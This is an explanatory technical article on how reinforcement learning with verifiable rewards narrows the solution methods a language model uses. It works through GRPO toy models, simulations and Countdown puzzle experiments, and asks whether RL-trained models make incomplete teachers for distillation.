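# How single reinforcement-learning runs lose valid ways of solving a problem, and whether the trained model is a reliable teacher

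## Solution modes, verifiable rewards and teacher models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the right ones more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and code. Models trained this way become more accurate but often use fewer of the valid ways to solve a problem. This narrowing may also spread to other models, because laboratories now use RL-trained models as teachers.

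### One problem, two routes

In one problem from GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems, Henry sets out to bake twice as many cookies as last year. He bakes 15 more than planned, drops 5 while setting them out to cool, and has 110 left. How many did he bake last year?

Zhou and Li (2026) print several models' solutions to the cookie problem in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*. One solution works backward from 110, adding 5 to get the 115 cookies before the accident, subtracting 15 to get the 100 intended, and halving that to get 50. Another calls last year's number x, writes (2x + 15) − 5 = 110, and finds x = 50.

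A program that reads only the final number gives both solutions a reward of 1. It would also give 1 to a muddled derivation that happened to end in 50. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) make this point formally in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, where a reward means only that the checker accepted the answer, and some steps may still be wrong. The reward is also no higher for a new approach. As d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), the thousandth copy of the equation and the first backward solution get the same reward.

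### How the reward reaches the model

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. This process gives every possible response some probability. Researchers call the model, viewed as a distribution over responses, a policy, and a single response drawn from it a rollout.

Many of the runs in this field use an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It draws a group of rollouts for the same problem and compares each one with the rest. The comparison yields a number called the advantage:

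advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes eight rollouts for the cookie problem. Five use the equation and reach 50, one works backward and reaches 50, and two reach wrong answers. The mean reward is 6/8 = 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Rollouts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five by equation, correct | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
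| One backward, correct | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| Two wrong | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |

The exact figures depend on the convention used for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by seven instead of eight when calculating it changes 0.58 to 0.54. The signs stay the same, and they determine the direction of the update. GRPO raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in responses with a negative one.

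All six correct rollouts get the same advantage. Five of them used an equation and one worked backward, so the equation method gets a total advantage of 2.89, compared with 0.58 for working backward. This difference comes entirely from how often the policy happened to use each method, since the formula is the same for both.

The push also depends on the other rollouts' rewards. A single success among eight rollouts has an advantage of +2.65. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero (implementations keep the standard deviation slightly above zero to avoid dividing zero by zero). So once a model always solves a problem, the reward on that problem does nothing to bring back a route the model has stopped using.

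### What counts as a different solution

A solution mode is a class of correct responses that solve a problem in the same way. The number of modes depends on the rule for deciding which solutions are the same, and the cookie problem has a different number under almost every rule.

Zhou and Li group solutions by how the calculation starts, which gives three modes for this problem: adding back the dropped cookies, writing out the full equation, and a shortcut that nets the 15 against the 5 and starts from 2x = 110 − 10. Grouping solutions only by whether they use algebra would merge the last two. Grouping by exact wording would make nearly every response its own mode, since even swapping x for n would create a new one. Grouping by final answer would leave a single mode, because every correct response ends in 50.

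Zhou and Li print a solution from OLMo-3, an openly released model, that starts with 110 + 5 = 115 and continues with 2x + 15 = 115. They classify it as working backward because of its opening, but someone sorting by method could reasonably call it algebra.

For other tasks, the final answer is the right thing to compare. There are usually many valid ways to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour, and each colouring can count as a separate mode. d'Aliberti and colleagues study both kinds of task.

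One way to apply the rule is to compare tokens, which takes little compute but counts a rephrasing as a new solution. A second language model can judge the responses instead, but it has to be run on every one, and the diversity score then depends on how it classifies them. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this trade-off by using only tasks where the program that checks an answer can also identify its mode, which limits them to tasks built for the purpose.

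Given such a rule, Yu and colleagues define mode collapse using only the responses that are correct and validly reasoned. Let q(z) be the share of these responses in mode z. The effective number of modes is exp(H), where H = −Σ q(z) ln q(z) is the entropy of the shares. Two modes used equally often give an effective number of 2, a 90 to 10 split gives 1.38, and a 99 to 1 split gives 1.06. Collapse is a substantial fall in this number during training that suppresses modes the starting policy used with some regularity. The suppressed modes seldom vanish entirely, because a language model generally leaves some tiny probability on any response it could write.

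The definition excludes two changes that don't remove any way of solving the problem but can look like collapse because they make the output more predictable. In the first, the policy learns to move probability from wrong answers to right ones. In the second, it starts phrasing every backward solution identically but uses the backward route as often as before.

Training on human feedback was known to reduce diversity before RLVR came into wide use. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that it substantially reduced the variety of a model's responses to the same input, compared with supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

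### Counting problems and counting modes

Let p be the chance that a single rollout solves a given problem. The chance that at least one of k independent rollouts solves it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that the model solves with probability p = 0.02 per attempt has a pass@64 of 0.73. Problem coverage is the share of a set of problems that the model solves at least once in a fixed number of samples, so a problem it rarely solves counts as much as one it solves routinely, provided a success appears in the samples. Mode coverage is a stricter measure, defined as the share of a single problem's valid modes that appear in those samples.

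On the cookie problem, a model lost one solution mode but could still solve the problem. Zhou and Li drew 64 rollouts from each model. Before RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, got 59 right, and 10 of those worked backward. After RLVR, in a version called SimpleRL, none of the 64 rollouts worked backward and 53 used the equation. Both versions solved the problem, so pass@64 is 1 for both.

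The absence of the backward route from all 64 rollouts is unlikely to be luck. If the route had kept its old frequency of 10 in 64, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 50,000. The model could still use it at a low rate, though, since a route with a frequency of 4.6% would be missing from about one in twenty sets of 64 rollouts. Zhou and Li also chose this problem as an illustration, so it shows that such a loss can happen but gives little evidence of how often. On the same problem, OLMo-3 used the backward route more often after its full training than after the first stage. The route appeared in 1 of 64 rollouts after training on example answers, 8 after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and 6 after RLVR, when all 64 answers were correct.

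Mode coverage rises when accuracy rises, a weakness that d'Aliberti and colleagues identify in the closely related count of distinct correct answers. If a response is correct with probability p, and a correct response falls in mode c with probability q(c), then mode c appears at least once in k rollouts with probability 1 − (1 − p·q(c))^k. Averaging this over the modes gives the expected coverage. Here are three invented policies on a problem with two modes.

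| Accuracy p | Split between modes | Effective number of modes | pass@8 | Expected mode coverage at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 : 50 | 2.00 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 0.60 | 50 : 50 | 2.00 | above 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 99 : 1 | 1.06 | above 0.99 | 0.54 |

Training that moved a policy from the middle row to the bottom row would cut mode coverage nearly in half while pass@8 stayed close to 1. Training that moved a policy from the top row to the bottom row would triple mode coverage, even though the policy had gone from an even split between modes to using one almost exclusively. Comparisons of mode coverage before and after training therefore need to account for accuracy or use a measure computed only on correct responses.

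A model can also stop solving some problems while its average score improves. For example, suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time before training. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy rises from 17.5% to 45%, but its expected problem coverage at 64 samples falls from 98% to 50%.

### Learning from a teacher model

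Distillation trains a student model with guidance from a teacher model. In the simpler form, the teacher writes solutions and the student learns to predict that text token by token. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that this causes a problem when the student generates its own solutions, because it has to continue from its own text. An early mistake can lead it into a situation that the teacher's solutions don't cover.

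In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher scores each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to having each of your own chess moves graded, and compares learning from the teacher's own solutions to watching a grandmaster play in positions a novice will rarely reach. A common score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher gives a token 0.6 and the student gave it 0.2, the score is +1.1 and the update makes the token more likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.01, the score is −3.0 and the update makes it less likely.

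Either form could pass on the teacher's missing mode. Solutions written by the SimpleRL model would contain few or no backward ones, so the student would have almost none to copy. In the on-policy form, a student that opened with 110 + 5 might get a score like the earlier −3.0 for a sound first step because the teacher seldom starts that way. The student could plausibly lose the mode too, but this isn't established, since it may keep ways of solving problems from its own earlier training.

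Laboratories still have practical reasons to choose RL-trained teachers. RLVR makes no progress on problems that a model never solves, which affects small models most. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) describes the usual workaround, in which developers collect a strong model's written reasoning, discard what fails a check against the known answers, and train smaller models on the rest. The developers of DeepSeek R1 and several other models also used such text to restart training from an earlier version of the same model before another round of reinforcement learning. Filtering against known answers is another check on correctness, so it can't restore a solution method that the teacher no longer uses.

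The on-policy form is also used in released models. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *MOPD* that Xiaomi used RL-trained specialists to teach its model MiMo-V2-Flash. They value the method because teams can train the specialists in parallel and because the student gets feedback on every token of its own text, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole response.

Solving problems and teaching are different abilities, however. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had teachers continue partial solutions written by a student. The teachers could be substantially less accurate on these than when they started from scratch. Further reinforcement learning on whole problems raised the teacher's own accuracy but improved its continuations only a little. A teacher can therefore be unreliable when continuing a student's work on a problem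 it solves easily by itself, for a reason unrelated to missing modes. Researchers who attribute a student's weakness to its teacher's missing modes have to rule out this other cause.

### A strong but incomplete teacher

Lu, Chen and Tang (2026) argue in *Beyond the Best Teacher* that a single RL run can produce "a strong reasoner yet an incomplete teacher", because it often amplifies only some of the valid solution modes. They describe the correct solutions to a problem as a landscape with several basins, and each RL-trained model as a "local probe" that has explored one part of it. Their remedy is to train several complementary teachers and distil them into one student.

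Their thesis is about modes, but their test of whether a teacher covers a training problem is how often it gets the right answer. The SimpleRL model would pass that test on the cookie problem without ever working backward. The argument bundles together three claims that need separate evidence:

1. An RLVR run loses solution modes: its correct responses concentrate on fewer ways of solving a problem.
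2. An RLVR run loses problems: some that the starting model could solve within a given number of samples become unsolvable within the same number.
3. A student inherits the gaps: what the teacher lost goes missing from the student as well.

A model that can no longer solve a problem has lost every mode of solving it, at least within that many samples, but the cookie case shows that a model can lose a mode and still solve the problem. Showing that a mode was lost requires a rule for when two solutions count as the same, and a comparison of correct responses from before and after training. Lost problems can be shown without such a rule, given enough samples from both models on the same problems. It is hardest to show that a student inherited a loss from its teacher. The student may never have had the missing route, or may have lost it because any further training would have narrowed its range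 of solutions. A fair test therefore compares the student with its own earlier self and with students that learned from a broader teacher.

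## A toy policy with two equally good answers

The toy policy can give only three responses to a problem. Two are correct, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.20, and each is a separate solution mode. The third stands for every wrong answer and has probability 0.50. Because the policy is so small, we can calculate exactly how RLVR affects the two modes. The calculation shows that training tends to eliminate the less probable correct answer, even though a standard training objective favours neither.

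### The best policy keeps the starting ratio

Developers often maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from the policy that training started from, which researchers call the reference policy. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If π(y) is the probability of response y under the current policy and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference policy, then

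KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

and the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where R(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two lines of algebra prove it:

J(π) = β Σ π(y) [R(y)/β + ln π_ref(y) − ln π(y)]

J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π\*) + β ln Z

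The term β ln Z is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. So J is highest when π equals π\*. The formula for π\* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* recommends reading it that way.

Two correct responses have the same reward, so the same factor exp(R/β) multiplies both of their probabilities and the ratio between them doesn't change. With β = 1, the best policy gives the two correct answers probabilities of 0.44 and 0.29, and wrong answers 0.27. With β = 0.1, the correct answers get 0.60 and 0.40, and wrong answers get almost nothing. The ratio between the correct answers is 1.5 in both cases, as it was at the start. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode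 Collapse* that the ratio stays the same for any β above zero.

Removing the penalty doesn't create a preference between the two answers either. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that without it, every policy that puts all its probability on correct answers earns the maximum reward. A policy that splits 60 to 40 between the two answers, one that splits evenly and one that always gives the same answer all score exactly 1. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) therefore ask, in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, why valid modes disappear when the objective doesn't distort the balance between them.

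### The update favours the more common answer

The answer depends on how the policy moves during training. A softmax policy gives each response i a score z_i, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k)

Raising z_i raises p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_k at the rate p_i p_k. Adding up the effects on the average reward r̄ gives a slope of p_i(r_i − r̄). The quantity in brackets is the advantage a_i, here without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Training by gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to its slope, so dz_i/dt = p_i a_i. Since ln(p_i/p_j) is just z_i − z_j,

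d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

This is the central theorem of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026). The factor p_i appears because the more often a policy gives an answer, the more often training reinforces it, as with the equation method in the cookie problem.

In the toy policy the average reward is 0.5.

| Response | Probability | Advantage | Probability × advantage |
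|---|---|---|---|
| First correct answer | 0.30 | +0.5 | +0.15 |
| Second correct answer | 0.20 | +0.5 | +0.10 |
| Wrong answers | 0.50 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Both correct answers become more likely relative to the wrong ones. But the first gains probability faster, and its higher probability makes its next update even larger.

Solving these equations over time shows how much diversity the policy has lost by the time it reaches each level of accuracy. The last two columns give training time in arbitrary units, first for the plain rule above and then for the same rule with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, assuming very large groups.

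| Accuracy | First answer's share of correct responses | Effective number of modes | Time, plain rule | Time, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 1.96 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 69% | 1.85 | 9 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 83% | 1.58 | 66 | 12 |
| 99.9% | 93% | 1.30 | 560 | 36 |

The policy loses little diversity as its accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. Most of the loss comes later, when the policy solves the problem nearly every time and further training barely improves accuracy.

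It also happens slowly, because the advantage of a correct answer equals the share of wrong answers, which is shrinking. With equal rewards and the plain rule, the ratio eventually grows only about as fast as the square root of training time. Sinha and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but that would require a constant gap between the two signals.

As accuracy rises, the drift between correct modes slows less under GRPO than under the plain rule. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the drift under GRPO is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of wrong answers. Under the plain rule it is proportional to q(1 − q). As accuracy rises from 50% to 99%, that factor falls 25-fold under the plain rule but only fivefold under GRPO. Small groups slow GRPO further, because a group whose answers are all correct adds nothing to the drift. At 99% accuracy,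 this happens with 92% of groups of eight.

Rad and colleagues also prove that, under these dynamics, the correct mode with the largest starting share eventually ends up with all the probability. Among wrong answers, by contrast, the most common one is penalized most, so their probabilities even out as they shrink toward zero.

### What the calculation assumes

The equations leave out the KL penalty and use exact averages in place of sampled groups. They also ignore clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a response's probability. Clipping matters least of the three, since Rad and colleagues find that it doesn't change the main drift when steps are small.

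A bigger assumption is that each mode has a single logit, independent of the other modes' logits. Working backward on the cookie problem can be worded in an enormous number of ways, and one logit can represent them all only if reinforcing one wording also makes the others more likely. Lochab and colleagues and Rad and colleagues make this assumption when they treat a cluster of responses as one choice.

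If each wording had its own independent logit, the outcome could reverse. Suppose the mode at 0.30 consisted of two wordings at 0.15 each, while the mode at 0.20 had one. Each of the two wordings would receive a signal of 0.075 and the single wording 0.10, so the smaller mode would gain on the larger. A language model falls somewhere between these extremes. Its parameters are shared across wordings, modes and training problems, so a mode that is rare on one problem may get reinforcement from another.

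Sinha and colleagues tested a case in which responses do share parts. An agent moves step by step through a grid to one of two end points with the same reward. There are 35 paths to one and 7 to the other, and many paths share steps. Trained with GRPO, the agent reached both end points early on, but later nearly all its samples ended at the one with 35 paths, despite a bonus for entropy (randomness in the policy's choices). Since the agent had already found both end points, a failure to explore can't explain the shift.

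### Breaking an exact tie

If both correct answers start at a probability of 0.25, their signals are equal and the exact equations keep them tied forever. Sampled training tends to break the tie, because in a group of eight rollouts from that policy, the two answers appear equally often only about 20% of the time. In the other 80% of groups, one answer gets a larger push by chance, and the feedback favours it from then on.

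Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so going from 8 rollouts to 32 only halves them. Lochab and colleagues saw the effect in a small simulation with three correct outputs and no KL penalty. Starting from equal probabilities, GRPO collapsed onto an arbitrary one.

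The simulation by Li and colleagues is larger. Their policy chooses among 300 states, each representing a complete response. Two modes contain 20 correct states each, and the other 260 are wrong. Correct states start with a logit of 7 and wrong ones with a logit of 2, so before training the policy is right about 96% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between the modes. The researchers trained it with groups of 8, 16 or 32 rollouts and ran 50 trials for each size.

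The probabilities of the two modes drifted apart at every group size, generally further with smaller groups. They stayed equal in a noise-free version, which is equivalent to an infinitely large group. Since the modes had the same size, reward and starting probability, only sampling could have separated them. But each state has its own logit, so a mode can become more likely merely because a few of its states do. The simulation shows that chance can unbalance two modes, but its speed is a poor guide to how fast this would happen in a language model, where reinforcing one response also affects similar ones.

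### When a mode stops appearing in the samples

Once a mode becomes rare, a group of rollouts may not include it at all. A mode with a 2% probability is absent from a group of eight rollouts about 85% of the time (0.98⁸).

| Probability of the mode | Expected count in 8 rollouts | Absent from all 8 | Absent from all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1.00 | 34% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.40 | 66% | 19% |
| 2% | 0.16 | 85% | 52% |
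| 0.5% | 0.04 | 96% | 85% |

In the toy policy, the logit of a mode that doesn't appear in a GRPO group stays exactly the same, because the group's advantages add up to zero. The logit of any correct mode that does appear usually rises, so the absent mode falls behind. Lochab and colleagues place the danger where a mode is expected to appear well under once per group, and they call collapse past that point irreversible.

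Li and colleagues measured how often modes come back. They kept one mode at 20 states and gave the other 20, 10 or 5. They combined these sizes with the three group sizes and KL penalties of β = 0.01 and 0.05, for 900 runs in total. No run started with a mode close to being lost. Even a mode of 5 states had a starting probability of about 19%, or 1.5 expected appearances in a group of eight.

In 832 of the 900 runs (92.4%), a mode fell below one expected appearance per group within 1,000 training steps. Over the next 200 updates, that mode returned to one expected appearance in only 2.6% of those runs, and in the median run it fell quickly towards zero. Because a few runs did recover, "irreversible" is slightly too strong.

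These runs included the KL penalty, whose optimum keeps the starting ratio. The penalty does pull in the right direction, but the pull on a response is also proportional to that response's probability, so it is weakest on the modes that most need it. The penalty moves logit i at the rate

−β p_i [ln(p_i / π_ref,i) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

Suppose the toy policy's probabilities have gone from 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50 to 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. Under the plain rule, the reward then widens the log-ratio between the two correct answers at a rate of 0.070. A penalty narrows it at a rate of only 0.003 with β = 0.01, or 0.017 with β = 0.05.

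As accuracy approaches 100%, the reward has less effect on the policy and the penalty dominates. With exact gradients and unlimited time, the policy would return to the 60 to 40 split. In practice, the penalty doesn't restore a missing mode, because GRPO implementations usually estimate it from the same rollouts, which don't contain that mode. However, 200 updates are too few to rule out a slow recovery later.

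Training a language model gives a rare mode few chances to reappear on a given problem. In their language-model runs, Li and colleagues made three or five passes through the training problems with eight rollouts per problem each time, for a total of 24 or 40 rollouts per problem. A mode that stayed at 2% would have a 62% chance of never appearing in 24 rollouts and a 45% chance of never appearing in 40. To counter this, they store varied solutions from the starting model and replay them during training.

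### Does the objective cause the collapse, or the sampling?

Sinha and colleagues attribute collapse to the objective. They call it inevitable under expected-reward maximization, whatever the optimization algorithm, and treat finite sampling as secondary. Li and colleagues attribute collapse to finite sampling, because the objective they analyse preserves the starting ratio. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups study different settings.

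| Result | KL penalty | Starting shares | How the policy moves | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, theorem | No | Unequal | Exact gradient | The more common answer pulls ahead |
| Rad and colleagues | No | Unequal | Exact average under GRPO | The largest correct mode wins |
| Lochab and colleagues | No | Equal or unequal | Sampled groups | One correct answer wins, by head start or by chance |
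| Li and colleagues, 900 runs | Yes | Equal or unequal | Sampled groups | A mode usually becomes rare and seldom recovers |
| GX-Chen and colleagues, theory | Yes | Any | Not modelled; describes the optimum | Equally correct answers keep their ratio |

The objective alone doesn't explain the collapse. Without a KL penalty, it gives the same score to a collapsed policy and a varied one. The feedback comes from maximising the objective by gradient ascent on the logits, and a different update rule removes it even when the rewards are the same. Rad and colleagues analyse an update that multiplies each probability by exp(ηa_i), where η is the step size and a_i is the answer's advantage, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Two correct answers have the same advantage, so both get multiplied by the same number and their ratio never changes. With a KL penalty, the objective explains even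 less of the collapse, since exact training would end at the starting ratio.

Sampling is also only part of the cause. When one correct answer starts out more probable, the exact gradient widens its lead even without sampling noise. When the two start equal, noise creates the first gap and the feedback enlarges it. Lochab and colleagues' position fits both cases best. They hold that the objective doesn't determine how probability is split between correct answers, and that the training process shifts it towards whichever answer is ahead.

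*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen and colleagues, ICLR 2026) seems to side with those who blame the objective, but it defines collapse differently from Yu and colleagues. Its abstract says that the objective induces collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used", and it counts a policy as multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability. If two correct answers start at 15 to 1, the best policy under the penalty is also 15 to 1, so it fails this test because the objective hasn't repaired the original imbalance. By Yu and colleagues' definition, nothing has collapsed, because the effective number of modes is 1.26 before and after.

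Their argument is stronger when rewards differ slightly. If two responses start out equally likely and one gets 0.1 more reward, the best policy at β = 0.001 makes that one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A strict right-or-wrong reward never creates such a gap between correct answers, but adding a small bonus, for brevity for example, would.

GX-Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment whose results go beyond what their theory predicts. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and rewarded either answer equally as long as the format was right. They trained it with ordinary KL regularization, using several values of β and several random seeds. All but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer. In most of those runs the answer was 1, which the model already preferred before this training.

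The optimum would have kept the model's original ratio, so it can't explain why a run would lose one answer completely, or why some runs settled on 2 against the model's initial preference. Feedback and sampling noise together would produce both results.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies another cause of lost variety, one that doesn't arise in the toy policy. A softmax over three responses can represent any split, including the optimal one, but a language model may be unable to reach the optimal policy given by the formula. If it can't and β is small, even a slight gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety.

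Suppose a model could reach only two policies. One keeps the 60 to 40 split and is right 98% of the time, while the other gives only the first correct answer and is right 99% of the time. Their KL divergences from the starting policy are 0.60 and 1.14. The narrow policy gains 0.01 in reward and incurs an extra penalty of about 0.55β, so it scores higher whenever β is below about 0.018. Li and colleagues used β = 0.001 for their language models. The narrow policy scores higher here only because the model can't reach a policy that would score better than both.

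Changing the reward is one way to test the feedback explanation. Sinha and colleagues divide each correct response's reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer, with a floor to prevent extreme values. In the cookie problem's group of five equation solutions, one backward solution and two wrong answers, each equation solution would earn 1.6 and the backward one would earn 8. After GRPO's normalization, each equation solution has an advantage of −0.17 and the backward one has an advantage of +2.5, so the update favors the rare answer over the common one.

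They tried this with the language model Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles for which a program can list every valid answer. Here is the share of valid answers found in samples from each trained model, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Ordinary GRPO | Reward divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Finding causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| Reconstructing 3D block structures | 32% | 90% |
| Finding Boolean expressions | 10% | 61% |

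The gains support the idea that frequency-weighted updates narrow the range of a language model's answers too. They don't show whether head starts or chance matter more, since the new reward counteracts an imbalance whatever its cause. Because the comparison is between trained models, it also doesn't show how much of the original range GRPO removed.

Repeating a run from the same starting model with different random seeds would better separate the effect of a head start from that of chance. The runs should keep the same mode if a head start decides the outcome, but should vary in which mode they keep if the modes start nearly level and chance decides.

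## Countdown: runs in which every valid solution can be listed

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle that often has more correct answers than the toy policy's two, but still few enough for a program to list them all. Zhou and Li used it to measure how many valid solutions a language model stops producing during RLVR, and to test whether the model could still carry out those solutions.

### Listing every solution

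The player gets three or four numbers and a target, and has to reach the target using each number exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and parentheses. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, solutions include 4 × 7 + 5 − 9, 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 and (9 − 5) × 7 − 4.

A program can find all the solutions by brute force. In the method from *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), the program picks two numbers, combines them with one operation, puts the result back with the rest, and repeats until one number is left. With four numbers, the first step has 24 choices (6 pairs times 4 operations), the second has 12, and the last has 4, for 1,152 paths in all.

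Zhou and Li's solver merges expressions that differ only in the order or grouping of additions and multiplications, so 5 + 7 × 4 − 9 counts as the same solution as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9. A second solver that shared no code with the first produced identical lists for 500 puzzles.

Solution coverage is mode coverage, counting each solution on the solver's list as a mode. The researchers also group solutions more coarsely by their opening, meaning the first number and operation. For example, 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 share the opening "4 ×", while (9 − 5) × 7 − 4 has the opening "9 −". A set of 150 test puzzles has 379 openings that lead to a solution, about 2.5 per puzzle.

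### Two training runs

Zhou and Li trained the first model themselves, starting from Qwen2.5-3B. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that compares each rollout with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of with a group of other rollouts. They drew one rollout per puzzle at a time, used no KL penalty, and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every 25 steps.

The second run, by the developer philschmid, is public. *Model Card for qwen-2.5-3b-r1-countdown a mini R1 experiments* describes a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained with GRPO. Zhou and Li removed 15 test puzzles that might have been in the model's training data, leaving 135. They drew 320 rollouts per puzzle from each checkpoint they compared.

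| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage at 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

From step 50 to step 275 of the PPO run, single-attempt accuracy rose from 0.051 to 0.285 while solution coverage fell by two thirds, from 0.337 to 0.111. Zhou and Li call the rise in accuracy "more than fiftyfold", but it is 5.6-fold by these figures. Their description would fit a rise measured from step 25, when accuracy was 0.005. In the GRPO run, accuracy rose 3.5-fold and coverage fell by 43%.

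In the PPO run, the model lost most of the coverage it had at step 50, but its final coverage was no lower than the untrained model's. Fewer than 3% of the untrained model's responses had a valid format, so few of its solutions could count. Coverage more than tripled in the first 50 steps as the model learned to write answers the checker could read, and by step 275 it was back near its original level. After step 150, coverage kept falling and accuracy didn't improve.

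Zhou and Li found that solution coverage fell even on the 58 puzzles that the PPO model solved at both step 50 and step 275, so the fall in average coverage wasn't simply due to the model no longer solving some puzzles. On these 58, pass@1 rose from 0.117 to 0.737 while coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286. Higher accuracy normally raises coverage, so a fall of about half is strong evidence that the correct answers had become concentrated on fewer solutions. The result also doesn't depend much on which solutions count as the same. Across all 150 puzzles, coverage fell by 53% to 68% under six other ways of grouping solutions, such as by the first pair of numbers combined.

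The PPO run lost whole puzzles as well as individual solutions. It solved 91 puzzles at step 50, but at step 275 it solved only 58 of those and no new ones. Zhou and Li drew up to 2,048 rollouts for each of the 33 lost puzzles, and none succeeded.

However, the late model never gave a readable answer to any of the 33 in the original 320 samples, so it may have failed to finish an answer rather than failed to find one. Across the whole test set, it gave a readable answer in only 29% of rollouts, and nearly all of those were correct. The researchers also had the model continue failed attempts at the lost puzzles from a point where it could try again. With no arithmetic added, 11.7% of the continuations reached a valid solution, so the model could still solve at least some of the puzzles it had lost under ordinary sampling.

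### Starting a solution and finishing it

A solution can disappear because the model no longer starts it, or because the model starts it and then gets the arithmetic wrong. Zhou and Li separate the two by writing the chance of solving a puzzle through a given opening as a product:

P(solve through opening b) = P(start with b) × P(finish correctly, given a start with b)

Their first test measured how much probability the early and late checkpoints gave to each token of valid solutions written by the solver. In the PPO run, the log-probability of tokens up to the first operation fell by an average of 4.50 nats (natural-log units) between steps 25 and 275, while that of later tokens fell by 0.28. Training therefore divided the probability of a typical early token by about 90 and that of a typical later token by about 1.3. In the GRPO run, the average drops were 8.08 and 0.71 nats.

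The ratios of 16 to 1 and 11 to 1 somewhat overstate the contrast, because they are averages per token and the opening is short. Over whole solutions in the PPO run, the opening lost 8.5 nats and the rest lost 3.1, so about a quarter of the loss came after the first operation. Some of the loss may also reflect the solver's wording. The token position with the largest drop already had a typical probability of about 1 in 5,000 at step 25, which suggests that even the early model was unlikely to write the text that way.

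In the second test, the researchers ended the prompt with the opening of a solution, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and counted how often the model continued it to a valid solution.

| | PPO, step 50 | PPO, step 275 | GRPO, step 25 | GRPO, step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opening supplied | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.056 | 0.104 |
| First number and operation supplied | 0.113 | 0.212 | 0.131 | 0.188 |

At step 275 of the PPO run, supplying the opening raised the completion rate from 0.018 to 0.212, a nearly twelvefold increase that Zhou and Li emphasize. Some increase is almost guaranteed, because the model then only has to finish the solution instead of also having to choose the opening. The increase at step 50, before most of the narrowing, was just as large in proportion. The 0.018 is also unusually low because the model did badly with this prompt when it had no opening to continue, solving the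 puzzle by any route in only 6% of attempts, compared with 28.5% in ordinary sampling.

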